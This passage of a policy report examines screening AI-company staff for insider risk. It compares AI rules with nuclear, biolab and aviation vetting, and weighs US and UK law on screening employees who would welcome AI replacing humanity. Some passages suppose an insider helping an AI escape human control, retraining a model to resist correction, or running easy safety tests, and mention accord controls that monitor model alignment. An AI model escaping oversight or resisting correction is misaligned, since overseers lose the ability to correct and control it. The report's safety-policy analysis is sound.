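| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Voluntary, but helps companies show that they comply with binding law | Background checks for staff who could reach unreleased weights | Leaves this to the company |
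| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding on the largest developers | Companies must publish how they protect weights from insiders and outsiders | Conduct |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Offers government help with vetting | Gives no criteria |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding until the department lifted it 18 days later | Cut off foreign staff from two models | Nationality |
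| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Does not mention vetting; its controls monitor models | Behaviour of models |

The EU code is the most specific about staff. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. They also agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that access, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

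Dana would pass an ordinary background check, which covers identity, qualifications, work history and criminal record. The training might be more useful, because a colleague who had heard her talk about helping an AI escape would at least know whom to tell.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". Many company policies deal only with theft, but the law also covers modification. The requirement would therefore apply to an employee who secretly retrained a model to resist correction, but not to one who deliberately did safety work badly, for example by running an easy version of a safety test.

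SB 53 also protects certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to let them report concerns anonymously. These are among the few provisions that could help with a reckless chief executive, because an employee could report the danger without knowing whether the executive was careless about human survival or just wanted to beat a competitor.

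### Memorandum 11 and the dispute over foreign staff

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster, but it also briefly offers AI companies help with vetting staff. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by early October, to protect the most advanced American AI. Officials' help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and making data centres more secure. The memorandum does not specify which employees officials would vet, or for what.

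Another passage in the memorandum is relevant to secret loyalties, though it does not mention employees. It directs agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or significantly alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An engineer who gave such a system hidden aims would be doing what the passage is meant to prevent, but the proposed safeguards are contracts and testing, which apply regardless of the engineer's opinions.

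Officials' main concern about AI company staff is espionage. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that a separate executive order in June drew attention to insider-risk controls and aimed to keep American technology away from adversaries. DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology.

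That concern can turn into suspicion of foreigners in general. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, administration officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from using the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from the June order after the industry objected. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company said this applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

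Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everybody. It also had to stop its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

A senior official blamed the department's action on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The department does not seem to have acted because of anything the company's foreign employees had done. They were affected because a long-standing rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

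Nationality doesn't indicate whether someone wants AI to replace humanity. If successionist views were equally common among Americans and foreigners, removing every foreigner from a company would not change the proportion of successionists on its staff. The company would also lose many of the people it most needs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though many may since have become citizens.

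Foreign contacts are more relevant to espionage. Prosecutors say that the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI had been in touch with the Saudi royal family, the kind of connection a check of foreign contacts is meant to find. Just Security argues that the government should consider each person's contacts and conduct rather than exclude foreigners as a group. It cites existing arms-export rules, under which nationality alone need not bar an employee from controlled information. Employers can instead look at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials, and business ties there.

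Its proposal would vet employees more closely the more harm they could do. Most would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or cyberattacks would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move a model's raw weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, and companies could adapt the clearance guidelines to vet them.

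These few employees are also the ones a company would most need to worry about if any of its staff wanted to free an AI from human control. But Just Security suggests adapting guidelines such as those on foreign influence, foreign preference and money, and an American with no debts would pass all three. To have a chance of identifying Dana, a company would also need something like Guideline E, which covers unwillingness to follow rules. It applies equally to Americans and foreigners, whether they would break the rules for an AI, a foreign government or a large payment.

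### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses insider risk from the AI models that companies use internally, rather than from their developers. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

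The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems. Each company also promised that an internal team and an independent outside auditor would check that these controls work, and that a committee of independent board members would oversee both.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

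The White House described internal controls meant to "monitor the alignment of models", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which does not seem to include checks on staff. Nothing in the accord prevents the companies from adding rules about people when they write their standards in January.

Even without such rules, the accord could make some kinds of insider harm harder. An outside auditor who repeated a sample of safety tests might notice that one tester's results were always too good, whether the tester was a successionist or was just cutting corners. The board committee would receive reports from both the auditor and the company's own teams, so a chief executive would find it harder to hide a bad result. This depends on the committee being willing to challenge the executive, which may be difficult at a company whose founder controls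 enough votes to replace the board.

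## How do nuclear, biological and aviation employers screen their staff?

The US government lets AI companies decide how to vet their staff. Nuclear power companies, airlines and laboratories that handle deadly germs, however, must check people before giving them access to anything dangerous, and most must keep checking them afterwards. Owen, the imagined engineer who would welcome humanity's replacement, and Dana, who would help bring it about against her employer's orders, would face very different questions in each of these industries.

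### Nuclear power plants

Companies that run American nuclear power plants must judge a person "trustworthy and reliable" before letting them into protected areas without an escort. The federal rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR), also covers people who could affect the plant's safety or security "by electronic means, either on site or remotely", so a network administrator who works from home goes through the same process as a guard at the gate.

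With the applicant's signed consent, the company confirms their identity, asks employers about the past three years, reads their credit history, sends off their fingerprints for a criminal record check, and calls references who are not close relatives. The applicant also takes a standard psychological test, which a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist interprets. Anyone with a worrying score has an interview, and so does everyone whose job is critical to safety or security.

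The checks continue after the person starts work. Supervisors review everyone with access once a year, and the company updates criminal and credit records every five years. For reactor operators, armed guards and the people who run the plant's computer networks, it updates these records every three years and repeats the psychological assessment every five. Staff must report their own arrests and any colleagues whose behaviour worries them, and they take an exam on what to look for. Every 31 days, a manager must reapprove the list of people allowed into the most sensitive areas.

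A reviewing official at the company, not the government, decides whether to grant someone access. A person who is turned down can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an independent review by other managers, but has no access in the meantime. Other plants must also keep that person out, even with an escort, unless the person goes through the whole process again and passes.

Part 26 of the same code covers fitness for duty, with rules on drugs, alcohol and tiredness. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, it also requires help for employees with problems and a way to challenge a violation. Each year, plants carry out half as many random drug and alcohol tests as they have workers. If every draw includes everyone, an employee has about a 39% chance of being tested at least once in a year.

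Neither set of rules has a criterion about belief, but an applicant's ideas could matter in two ways. Plants tell the FBI centre that keeps the government's terrorist watch list who has access to the plant, so a known supporter of a terrorist group might be identified. Staff must also report behaviour that suggests "a potential threat to commit radiological sabotage". Owen would pass easily, because hoping that machines will inherit the Earth is neither a crime nor a threat to a reactor. If Dana told a colleague that she would damage the plant for a cause, the colleague would have to report it, and she would probably lose her access the same day.

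The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put more emphasis on staff trustworthiness after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to its *Access Authorization*. Its June 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, would relax some of the checks. The proposal would halve the rate of random tests for most plant employees, which would cut their yearly chance of being tested to about 22%. Operators, guards and certain supervisors would stay at the present rate. Plants would no longer have to recheck credit histories, and a supervisor who sees an employee often would not have to write an annual review.

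The agency, which has decades of experience with these checks, argues that "re-evaluations of credit history add little value" and that updated criminal records and watchful colleagues reveal problems better. Cost is also a factor, since the agency expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) accuses it of putting owners' savings before protection against attack. The proposal still seemed to be pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had completed under the same presidential order.

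### People who work with nuclear weapons

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains America's nuclear weapons, is stricter. Its *Human Reliability Program* rule, in the same online code, covers people who work with nuclear explosives, can get close to large amounts of weapons-usable material, or know the weak points in that material's protection during transport. All of them need a Q clearance, the department's highest level.

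Each person must pass four reviews every year: one by their supervisor, one by a doctor and a psychologist, one by a manager who also looks at drug and alcohol tests, and one by security staff. The psychologist interviews them every year and gives them a written test every third year. Some also take a lie detector test about espionage. Anyone who is off sick for five working days in a row must see a doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

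Supervisors have a list of 13 kinds of concern to report, including arrests, deceit, heavy drinking, drug use, repeated money trouble, suicidal tendencies, hostility to authority, breaking security rules, and threats to destroy property or life. Beliefs are not on the list. The last item, "any unusual conduct" that suggests someone is unreliable, is broad enough that a nervous supervisor might try to fit Owen's essays into it, though writing essays is weak evidence of whether someone follows procedures. The essays are more likely to come up in his clearance. Dana's willingness to defy orders would fit several items.

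A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off these duties at once. Removal alone does not justify cutting their pay. If a senior manager then revokes the certification, the employee has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to an under secretary. But the employee has to show that the manager was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* rule of May 2026 would have made many regulations, including the one that sets out these procedures, expire unless officials renewed them. The department withdrew the rule in July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim is still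 pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

The armed forces have their own Personnel Reliability Program for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Members need a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a records review and an interview with a certifying official, usually their commander. That official monitors them for as long as they hold the job and can suspend them quickly over an arrest, a debt or a new prescription. A more senior officer can review a decision to remove someone permanently.

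Opinions count most in screening for nuclear weapons duty. Defense Department policy has long demanded reliability in "allegiance, trustworthiness, conduct, behavior, and responsibility", and the selection standards have called for a positive attitude to the duty itself. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. This was understandable, because deterrence depends on officers who will carry out a valid order, but many people would want an officer who thought to ask that question. An AI company that removed safety staff for voicing unwelcome thoughts about the purpose of their work could likewise lose its most careful people.

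### Laboratories, and the case of Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

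If the FBI was right about him, there had been warning signs for years. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts read his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that his history of mental illness and criminal behaviour would have disqualified him from a clearance if the army had known about it. That history began before the institute hired him. He had broken into the houses of a sorority he was obsessed with. In 2000, a year before the letters, he told a counsellor that he had prepared poison for a young woman. The counsellor went to the police, who said they could do nothing without the woman's name. The panel thought the army could have discovered much of this, because he had signed forms that allowed it to look.

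Asking Ivins what he thought of humanity would probably not have revealed the risk he posed. Nothing in the public record suggests that he wanted humans to disappear. He was married and played the keyboard at his church, and prosecutors believed he acted partly because his vaccine programme was in danger of losing support.

The case started an argument about whether every laboratory with dangerous germs needed a reliability programme like the nuclear ones. Army laboratories already had one. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress called for much tighter oversight. Supporters could point out that spending on biological defence had given far more people access to these germs since 2001, which increased the number of possible insiders.

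In May 2009 the government's own science advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended against a national programme. The board found too little evidence that psychological tests and similar measures identify future attackers, and worried that intrusive checks would drive good scientists out of research the country needed. It preferred more careful hiring and a culture in which researchers look out for each other and report problems. A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion a few months later.

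The government's compromise took effect in 2013 under 42 CFR 73 and related rules. It classed the most dangerous germs and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola, as "Tier 1" agents. The FBI must check people's backgrounds before they can use these or any other agents on the wider controlled list. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people committed to a mental institution by a court, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The government can also refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a group that commits terrorism or other deliberate violent crimes, or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts for up to three years, and anyone refused has 180 days to appeal to the government.

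For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also judge whether a person is suitable, and keep doing so while the person has access. Staff must report problems in themselves and in each other. But each laboratory decides what makes someone unsuitable, and the right to appeal to the government does not cover its judgments.

That discretion makes this system the most likely to detect a wish for human extinction. Followers of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for instance, hope that people will stop having children until the species dies out. The movement is peaceful, so a follower with an otherwise unremarkable record would pass the FBI check. The laboratory could still ask about the belief, and might have good reason to, because someone who works with plague has the means to harm many people now. It should then ask whether the person approves of killing anyone, since a member who only wants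 fewer births rejects violence as plainly as most of their colleagues do.

### Pilots and airport workers, and the Germanwings crash

In aviation, doctors and security officials share the screening. A doctor approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines American airline pilots every year, or every six months from the age of 40. Pilots must disclose any history of mental illness, suicide attempts, drug dependence or drink-driving. Psychosis, bipolar disorder and substance dependence normally rule a pilot out. Airlines also run random drug and alcohol tests. A pilot who fails the medical can ask the FAA's chief doctor to reconsider, and can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

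Pilots and other workers who enter the secure parts of an airport also need a fingerprint-based criminal record check. They are disqualified if they have been convicted in the past ten years of any of a long list of crimes, including murder, hijacking, espionage, treason and sedition. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also checks their immigration status and compares their names with terrorist watch lists. Workers can challenge a mistaken record. These checks therefore reveal a worker's ideology only if the worker has already committed a crime for it or attracted an intelligence agency's attention. European rules go slightly further by having national authorities review intelligence on some aviation workers.

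Watch-list checks depend on the screener having access to the whole list. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general compared about 900,000 airport and airline workers with a government terrorism database and found 73 with links to terrorism whom TSA had missed because it was not authorised to see all the relevant codes. Workers with clean records can also cause harm. In 2018 a ground worker at Seattle's airport who had passed his checks took an empty airliner and crashed it on an island, killing himself.

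The worst recent failure involved a pilot's health. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot with the German airline Germanwings, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. On the outward flight that morning he had briefly set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, apparently as a rehearsal.

Lubitz had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression, and later returned with a medical certificate that carried a special note about it. French investigators found that he became ill again in late 2014 and saw several doctors, one of whom recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. The doctors did not alert the airline or the aviation authorities. German law on medical confidentiality allowed exceptions for danger to others but did not define them clearly.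 Lubitz hid his sick notes from the airline. He would have risked his career by disclosing his illness, and he had little insurance against losing it.

The lock he used was part of the stronger cockpit doors that airlines had fitted after September 2001 to keep out hijackers. Nobody outside could override it if a pilot inside wanted to keep the captain out.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people should always be in the cockpit. They relaxed this advice the next year, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. Since 2021, European airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them. They must also give pilots access to a support programme run largely by other pilots. Authorities also carry out random alcohol tests. The support programmes are perhaps the most important change,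 because they let a pilot in trouble seek help from someone other than an examiner who can end their career.

### Mistakes that organisations repeat

Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew on failures like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* to warn managers what not to do. They found that many sabotage cases at nuclear sites seem to have been attempts to send management a message, and that insiders also commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites.

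Managers can wrongly assume that serious betrayal happens only in other organisations. They may also trust background checks to solve the problem, even though people change after they join and some never had anything on their record. They rely on a single safeguard, assume that staff obey the security rules, and forget that insiders, such as the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz, who knew how the cockpit door worked, understand security measures well enough to get round them.

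Bunn and Sagan also caution against assuming that somebody will act on warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people in a shooting at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and exchanged emails with a well-known extremist preacher. His superiors gave him good reviews and passed him on to the next post. The FBI saw some of the emails and assumed they were for research. Hasan's opinions were a real warning. He is much closer to Dana than to Owen, because his opinions concerned violence in the present and he was in touch with someone who encouraged it.

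The killing of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is a harder case for anyone who thinks employers should ignore group membership. After the army stormed the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, in June 1984, security officials removed Sikh guards from her close protection. She had them brought back because she was unwilling to treat people as suspects over their religion. In October two of them shot her. The great majority of Sikhs in the police and army stayed loyal, but the officials had been right that the danger had risen. The officials could point to a specific and recent grievance, and two armed guards with close access to her were enough to kill her.

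Casinos, by contrast, assume that any dealer might steal. They film the tables constantly, make dealers show their empty hands, and have several people count the money. Bunn and Sagan (2018) include casinos among their comparisons in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*.

### Do the programmes work?

The best evidence that reliability programmes work is that disasters have been rare. No insider is known to have set off an American nuclear weapon or caused a meltdown at an American power plant. But locks, guards, two-person rules and luck contributed too, and no country has tested screening by running similar plants with and without it.

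Between 1975 and 1990 the military's programme took away the certification of roughly 2.5 to 5% of its members each year. In a programme of about 100,000 people, 4% would be 4,000. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, convictions and medical problems. Presumably some of these people would have made dangerous mistakes. Hardly any can have been future saboteurs, because otherwise there would also have been many saboteurs among the people whose problems the programme missed. The programme may have worked well at keeping drunk or careless people away from nuclear weapons, but almost all its removals were false alarms if the aim was to find saboteurs.

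Drug testing is easier to evaluate than screening for sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 35 years of results from power plants, which show that contractors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees, and that 25 to 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, often with synthetic urine. Plants check the laboratories by sending in samples they know to be positive, and regularly find mistakes this way. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has used data from 2016 to 2019 to develop ways of comparing plants' rates of violations and cheating. Employers cannot check screening for sabotage in a similar way, because they have no known future saboteurs to put through it.

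Lie detector tests show how hard it is to find very rare offenders directly. In 2003 a National Research Council panel requested by the Energy Department imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence justified. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would let eight of the spies pass.

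Pilots' mental health raises the same difficulty. In an anonymous survey that Harvard researchers published in 2016, about 4% of the pilots who answered said they had had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. If that was typical, grounding everyone with such thoughts would remove 4,000 of every 100,000 pilots, while airline pilots have deliberately crashed only a handful of planes over several decades. Fear of being grounded also leads pilots to hide problems. In a later survey of more than 3,700 American pilots, 56% said they had avoided medical care or withheld information when seeking it because they were afraid of losing their certificate. If an AI company punished employees for their opinions, it could expect them to hide those opinions too.

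Computers may do some of this monitoring in future. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, consider AI systems that monitor staff at nuclear sites around the clock. They warn of threats to privacy and fairness, and of the scarcity of data about real insiders. With few examples to learn from, software will have trouble recognising saboteurs, as people do.

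### How frontier AI companies compare

| System | Who it covers | Main checks | How often | Who decides, and who hears an appeal | Where beliefs could matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | People with unescorted access or electronic control | Past jobs, crime, credit, references, psychology, drugs and alcohol | Yearly review; records every three or five years | Company official; independent managers | Terrorist watch list; threats of sabotage |
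| Energy Department's Human Reliability Program | People near nuclear weapons or material | Q clearance, health, psychology, drugs and alcohol, sometimes a polygraph | Yearly | Senior manager; judge, then under secretary | The clearance; threats |
| Military Personnel Reliability Program | People who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons | Clearance, health, records, interview | Continuously | Commander; more senior officer | Allegiance; attitude to the duty |
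| Tier 1 laboratories | People who can use the most dangerous germs and toxins | FBI check; laboratory's own suitability assessment | FBI check every three years; suitability continuously | Government and laboratory; government hears appeals about its own decision only | Links to terrorism or violent groups; anything else the laboratory considers relevant |
| US airline pilots | All of them | Health, drugs and alcohol, crime, watch lists | Medical every six or 12 months | Doctor and FAA; National Transportation Safety Board | Watch lists; crimes such as sedition |
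| US airport staff | People who enter secure areas | Crime, immigration status, watch lists | Before access, with later checks for new information | Airport and TSA; both can correct errors | Watch lists; crimes such as sedition |
| Frontier AI companies | Whoever the company chooses | No binding US standard; signatories of the EU code check people who could reach unreleased weights | Company's choice | Company; no outside appeal specific to vetting | No published rule |

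A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, and its reactor operators need personal licences as well. The regulator can inspect the plant's screening and, as a last resort, shut the plant. An American company doesn't need a licence to train a frontier model, and neither do its engineers. If a company dismissed someone for tampering with a safety test, they could start at a rival the following month, and the rival might never find out why they left. Mitch and colleagues found that security rules are less effective when nobody checks compliance or can punish a failure. The strictest arrangement they outline for AI would let a new government agency inspect developers and suspend their operations.

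The nuclear rule already covers people who can affect a plant through a computer, so remote working makes less difference than one might expect. But a power plant still has fences, guards and a few places where serious damage is possible, while an AI company's engineers log in to data centres from homes and offices in several countries, and the people who can reach the weights may change every week. The 31-day list would transfer well to AI companies. A manager would have to approve by name, every month, each person who could read the weights, so the company would find people who had kept access from an old project.

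AI differs more sharply from uranium because models can be copied. A stock count can reveal the theft of a can of uranium, but not the copying of a model, because the original stays in place. Germs are a closer match, since a scientist can take an invisible speck of anthrax and grow more of it elsewhere. When Ivins's old institute counted its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records. Even a perfect count would not have revealed a speck taken from one of them. Employers handling models or germs have to watch what people do with the material, because checking that it is still there proves very little.

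The comparison also fails for chief executives. These programmes screen people based on their access, so a power company's chief executive who never enters the protected area or touches its controls may never be screened. This gap is modest in the nuclear industry, where the regulator limits what the executive can order, but larger at an AI company, where the executive decides when to release the model.

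Before the Energy Department adds a job to its Human Reliability Program, managers must determine whether physical barriers or other controls could make the job safe enough to leave out, and must introduce those controls if practical. An AI company could adopt this practice without screening anyone, starting by asking why any engineer needs to be able to copy a model's weights while working alone.

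## Could a company lawfully and usefully screen staff for such views?

A company that has limited what any one engineer can do alone may still want to know which of its staff would welcome the end of humanity. American law mostly allows private employers to ask about such views and act on the answers, though the law is less clear in California, where several frontier AI companies are headquartered. British law may forbid employers from doing this.

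### What American employers may do

In every US state except Montana, employment is normally "at will", so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, not private companies. An AI company in Texas could therefore probably refuse to hire Owen, the imagined engineer who would welcome humanity's replacement, simply because it disliked his essays.

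Owen would have more protection if his view were religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating over religion. The federal agency that enforces it counts a moral belief as religious if someone holds it as strongly as a traditional religious conviction, but excludes political philosophies and personal preferences. A follower of an AI church such as Way of the Future might well have a claim, but an atheist who reached the same conclusion through moral philosophy probably would not. In 2002 a California court ruled that veganism was not a religion under a similar state law, in the case of a computer contractor who lost a job offer because he refused a vaccine grown in chicken embryos.

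Title VII protects religions whether or not their teachings are decent. In 2002, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that Creativity, a white supremacist creed with no god, counted as a religion, and that a company had broken the law by demoting a supervisor over it. A company that dismissed Owen for belonging to an AI church could not defend itself by showing that the church's teachings were appalling.

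California also protects employees' political activities. Section 1101 of its Labor Code bans employers from making rules that control those activities, and section 1102 bans them from using the threat of dismissal to do so. In a 1979 case about a telephone company's treatment of gay people, the state's Supreme Court held that political activity under these sections includes "the espousal of a candidate or a cause". Owen's essays might qualify if they urged the public to support something, such as legal rights for AIs, but a remark at a party that humans have had their turn probably would not. The company could answer that it objected to the essays because of his job, not his politics. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

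Merely asking staff about such views could invite a legal challenge in California, where the constitutional right to privacy also binds private companies. In 1991 a state appeal court ruled against the retailer Target, which had given would-be security guards a psychological test that included statements about religion and sex. Target wanted to screen out unstable applicants, but it had not shown that these answers predicted job performance. The ruling is not a precedent, because Target settled before the state's Supreme Court could decide the case. An AI company would still face the same objection, because nobody has shown that successionist opinions predict sabotage. A 1988 federal law also stops most private employers from checking applicants' answers with a lie detector.

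### Would British law protect successionism?

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Equality Act 2010 bans employers from discriminating against staff or applicants over a religious or philosophical belief. The test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, a former head of sustainability at a property company, said his employer had dismissed him over his belief in man-made climate change. The judge, Michael Burton, held that such a belief could qualify and listed five criteria a belief must meet. Suppose Owen works in London and loses his job over his essays.

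An employee must first show that they genuinely hold the belief. Years of published essays would be good evidence. Someone who had posted a single joke about humans being obsolete would find this harder to show, and might not want to claim they meant it.

The second criterion requires a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available. "AI will replace us by 2100" looks like an opinion, since new evidence could change it. "A wiser successor ought to inherit the Earth" is a moral claim and would probably qualify as a belief. Oddly, the law may therefore protect Owen's hope better than the forecast of Ruth, his imagined colleague who expects the same future and dreads it. Ruth could improve her chances of protection by linking her forecast to a moral duty to prevent that future.

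The belief must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. Few subjects are weightier than whether human life should continue, but an employer might argue that Owen's belief concerns the distant future and does not affect how he lives.

Fourth, the belief needs a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It does not have to be a complete system of thought, according to Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson*, and it can be political. But Dechert's *Protection for Philosophical Beliefs in the Workplace* (2020) describes a vegetarian waiter whose belief met only two of the five criteria, sincerity and being worthy of respect. The judge reasoned that people give up meat for many different reasons. People become successionists for different reasons too, but a tribunal would consider Owen's own belief, and his essays presumably explain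 it. Someone merely indifferent to replacement would probably fail this test, because it is hard to show that not minding something is an important belief.

Owen is least likely to meet the last criterion, which requires the belief to be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights. If human dignity means that every person has a worth nobody may trade away, successionism seems to fail at once. Unlike a racist, who ranks some people below others, a successionist who thinks machines could matter more than people ranks everyone below machines.

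However, British judges have since made this test much easier to pass. Maya Forstater, a researcher who believes that people cannot change sex, lost her visiting fellowship at a think tank after colleagues complained about her comments. The first tribunal found her belief unworthy of respect, as Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Forstater v CGD Europe and others* (2022) recounts. An appeal tribunal overturned that finding in 2021. According to *Forstater v CGD Europe and Others*, it held that a belief fails the test only if expressing it would be "akin to Nazism or totalitarianism". Brown (2021), in *When is a belief not worthy of respect in a democratic society?*, adds that the tribunal mentioned beliefs "espousing violence and hatred in the gravest of forms", and that judges should focus on the belief, not on how someone has acted on it.

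Some beliefs still fail to qualify for legal protection. In *Mr A Cave v The Open University* (2023), an employment tribunal rejected a claim based on English nationalism because it found the claimant's belief incompatible with human dignity. In 2024 the appeal tribunal upheld a similar decision against a claimant called Thomas, whose version of English nationalism included hostility to Islam. According to Employment Law Worldview's *How low can you go*, prejudice alone would not have defeated his claim, because there is no fundamental right not to be offended by other people's beliefs.

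Whether a successionist would pass therefore depends on how they expect humanity to be replaced. Owen would probably pass if he hopes that people will freely choose to have fewer children while conscious machines carry on, since that violates nobody's rights, but he would fail if he approved of machines killing people. It is less certain whether a successionist would pass if they advocate no violence but think that AI may displace humanity whether or not people agree. The Discrimination Law Association (2021) quotes the appeal tribunal as excluding beliefs that involve a violation "tantamount to the destruction" of other people's rights, and displacing the whole species without its consent could fit that description. It also notes that the tribunal took account of how many people shared Forstater's belief, including respected academics. Owen could cite Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner,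 but not widespread support.

Employees with protected beliefs must still follow their employer's rules. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about a school worker's Facebook posts, that dismissing someone merely for expressing a protected belief is unlawful discrimination. An employer may still act if the person expressed the belief in an objectionable way and the response is proportionate. Dana, the imagined engineer who says she would help AI replace humanity against her employer's orders, could therefore lose her access to a training run even if a tribunal found that her belief was protected. The Equality Act also allows proportionate action to safeguard national security. A company might invoke this for a few roles, but it would need evidence that the danger was real.

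### Is screening worth the trouble?

The argument for screening is strongest for the few people who could do irreversible damage. The company could not undo the release of a dangerous model, so waiting for proof of bad intent might mean waiting too long. Owen has also published his view, so a manager could consider it without searching his private life. The company could act without ruining his career by giving him an equally well-paid job without access to the weights, much as a bank might keep a talented employee with gambling debts away from the vault.

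But Owen is a poor target for such a rule because he has been open about his views. After the first dismissal, every applicant would know which answer to give. The company would then lose honest successionists and keep those prepared to lie, who might be more willing to break other rules. It would also learn less about Dana, who would talk less freely to her friends if she could lose her job for it.

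Most of the people it excluded would also be harmless, as 784 of every 785 were in the worked example with invented numbers.

Screening could make the company's research worse too. Some staff at frontier AI companies are paid to think about whether models can suffer and what people would owe them if they could. A researcher who follows that question honestly has to consider whether a future AI might matter as much as a human, or more. If a colleague could report the researcher for writing this down, a cautious researcher would write something blander. A safety researcher who tried to state the case for replacing humans with AI fairly, in order to answer it, would have the same reason for caution.

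Managers could also use a rule against anti-humanist views to get rid of critics. The phrase "indifferent to humanity's future" is vague enough to fit many people whose work involves discussing human extinction, including those trying to prevent it. Two recent disputes, neither about anti-humanist views, help show how serious this danger is.

### OpenAI's dismissals and Devin Kim's lawsuit

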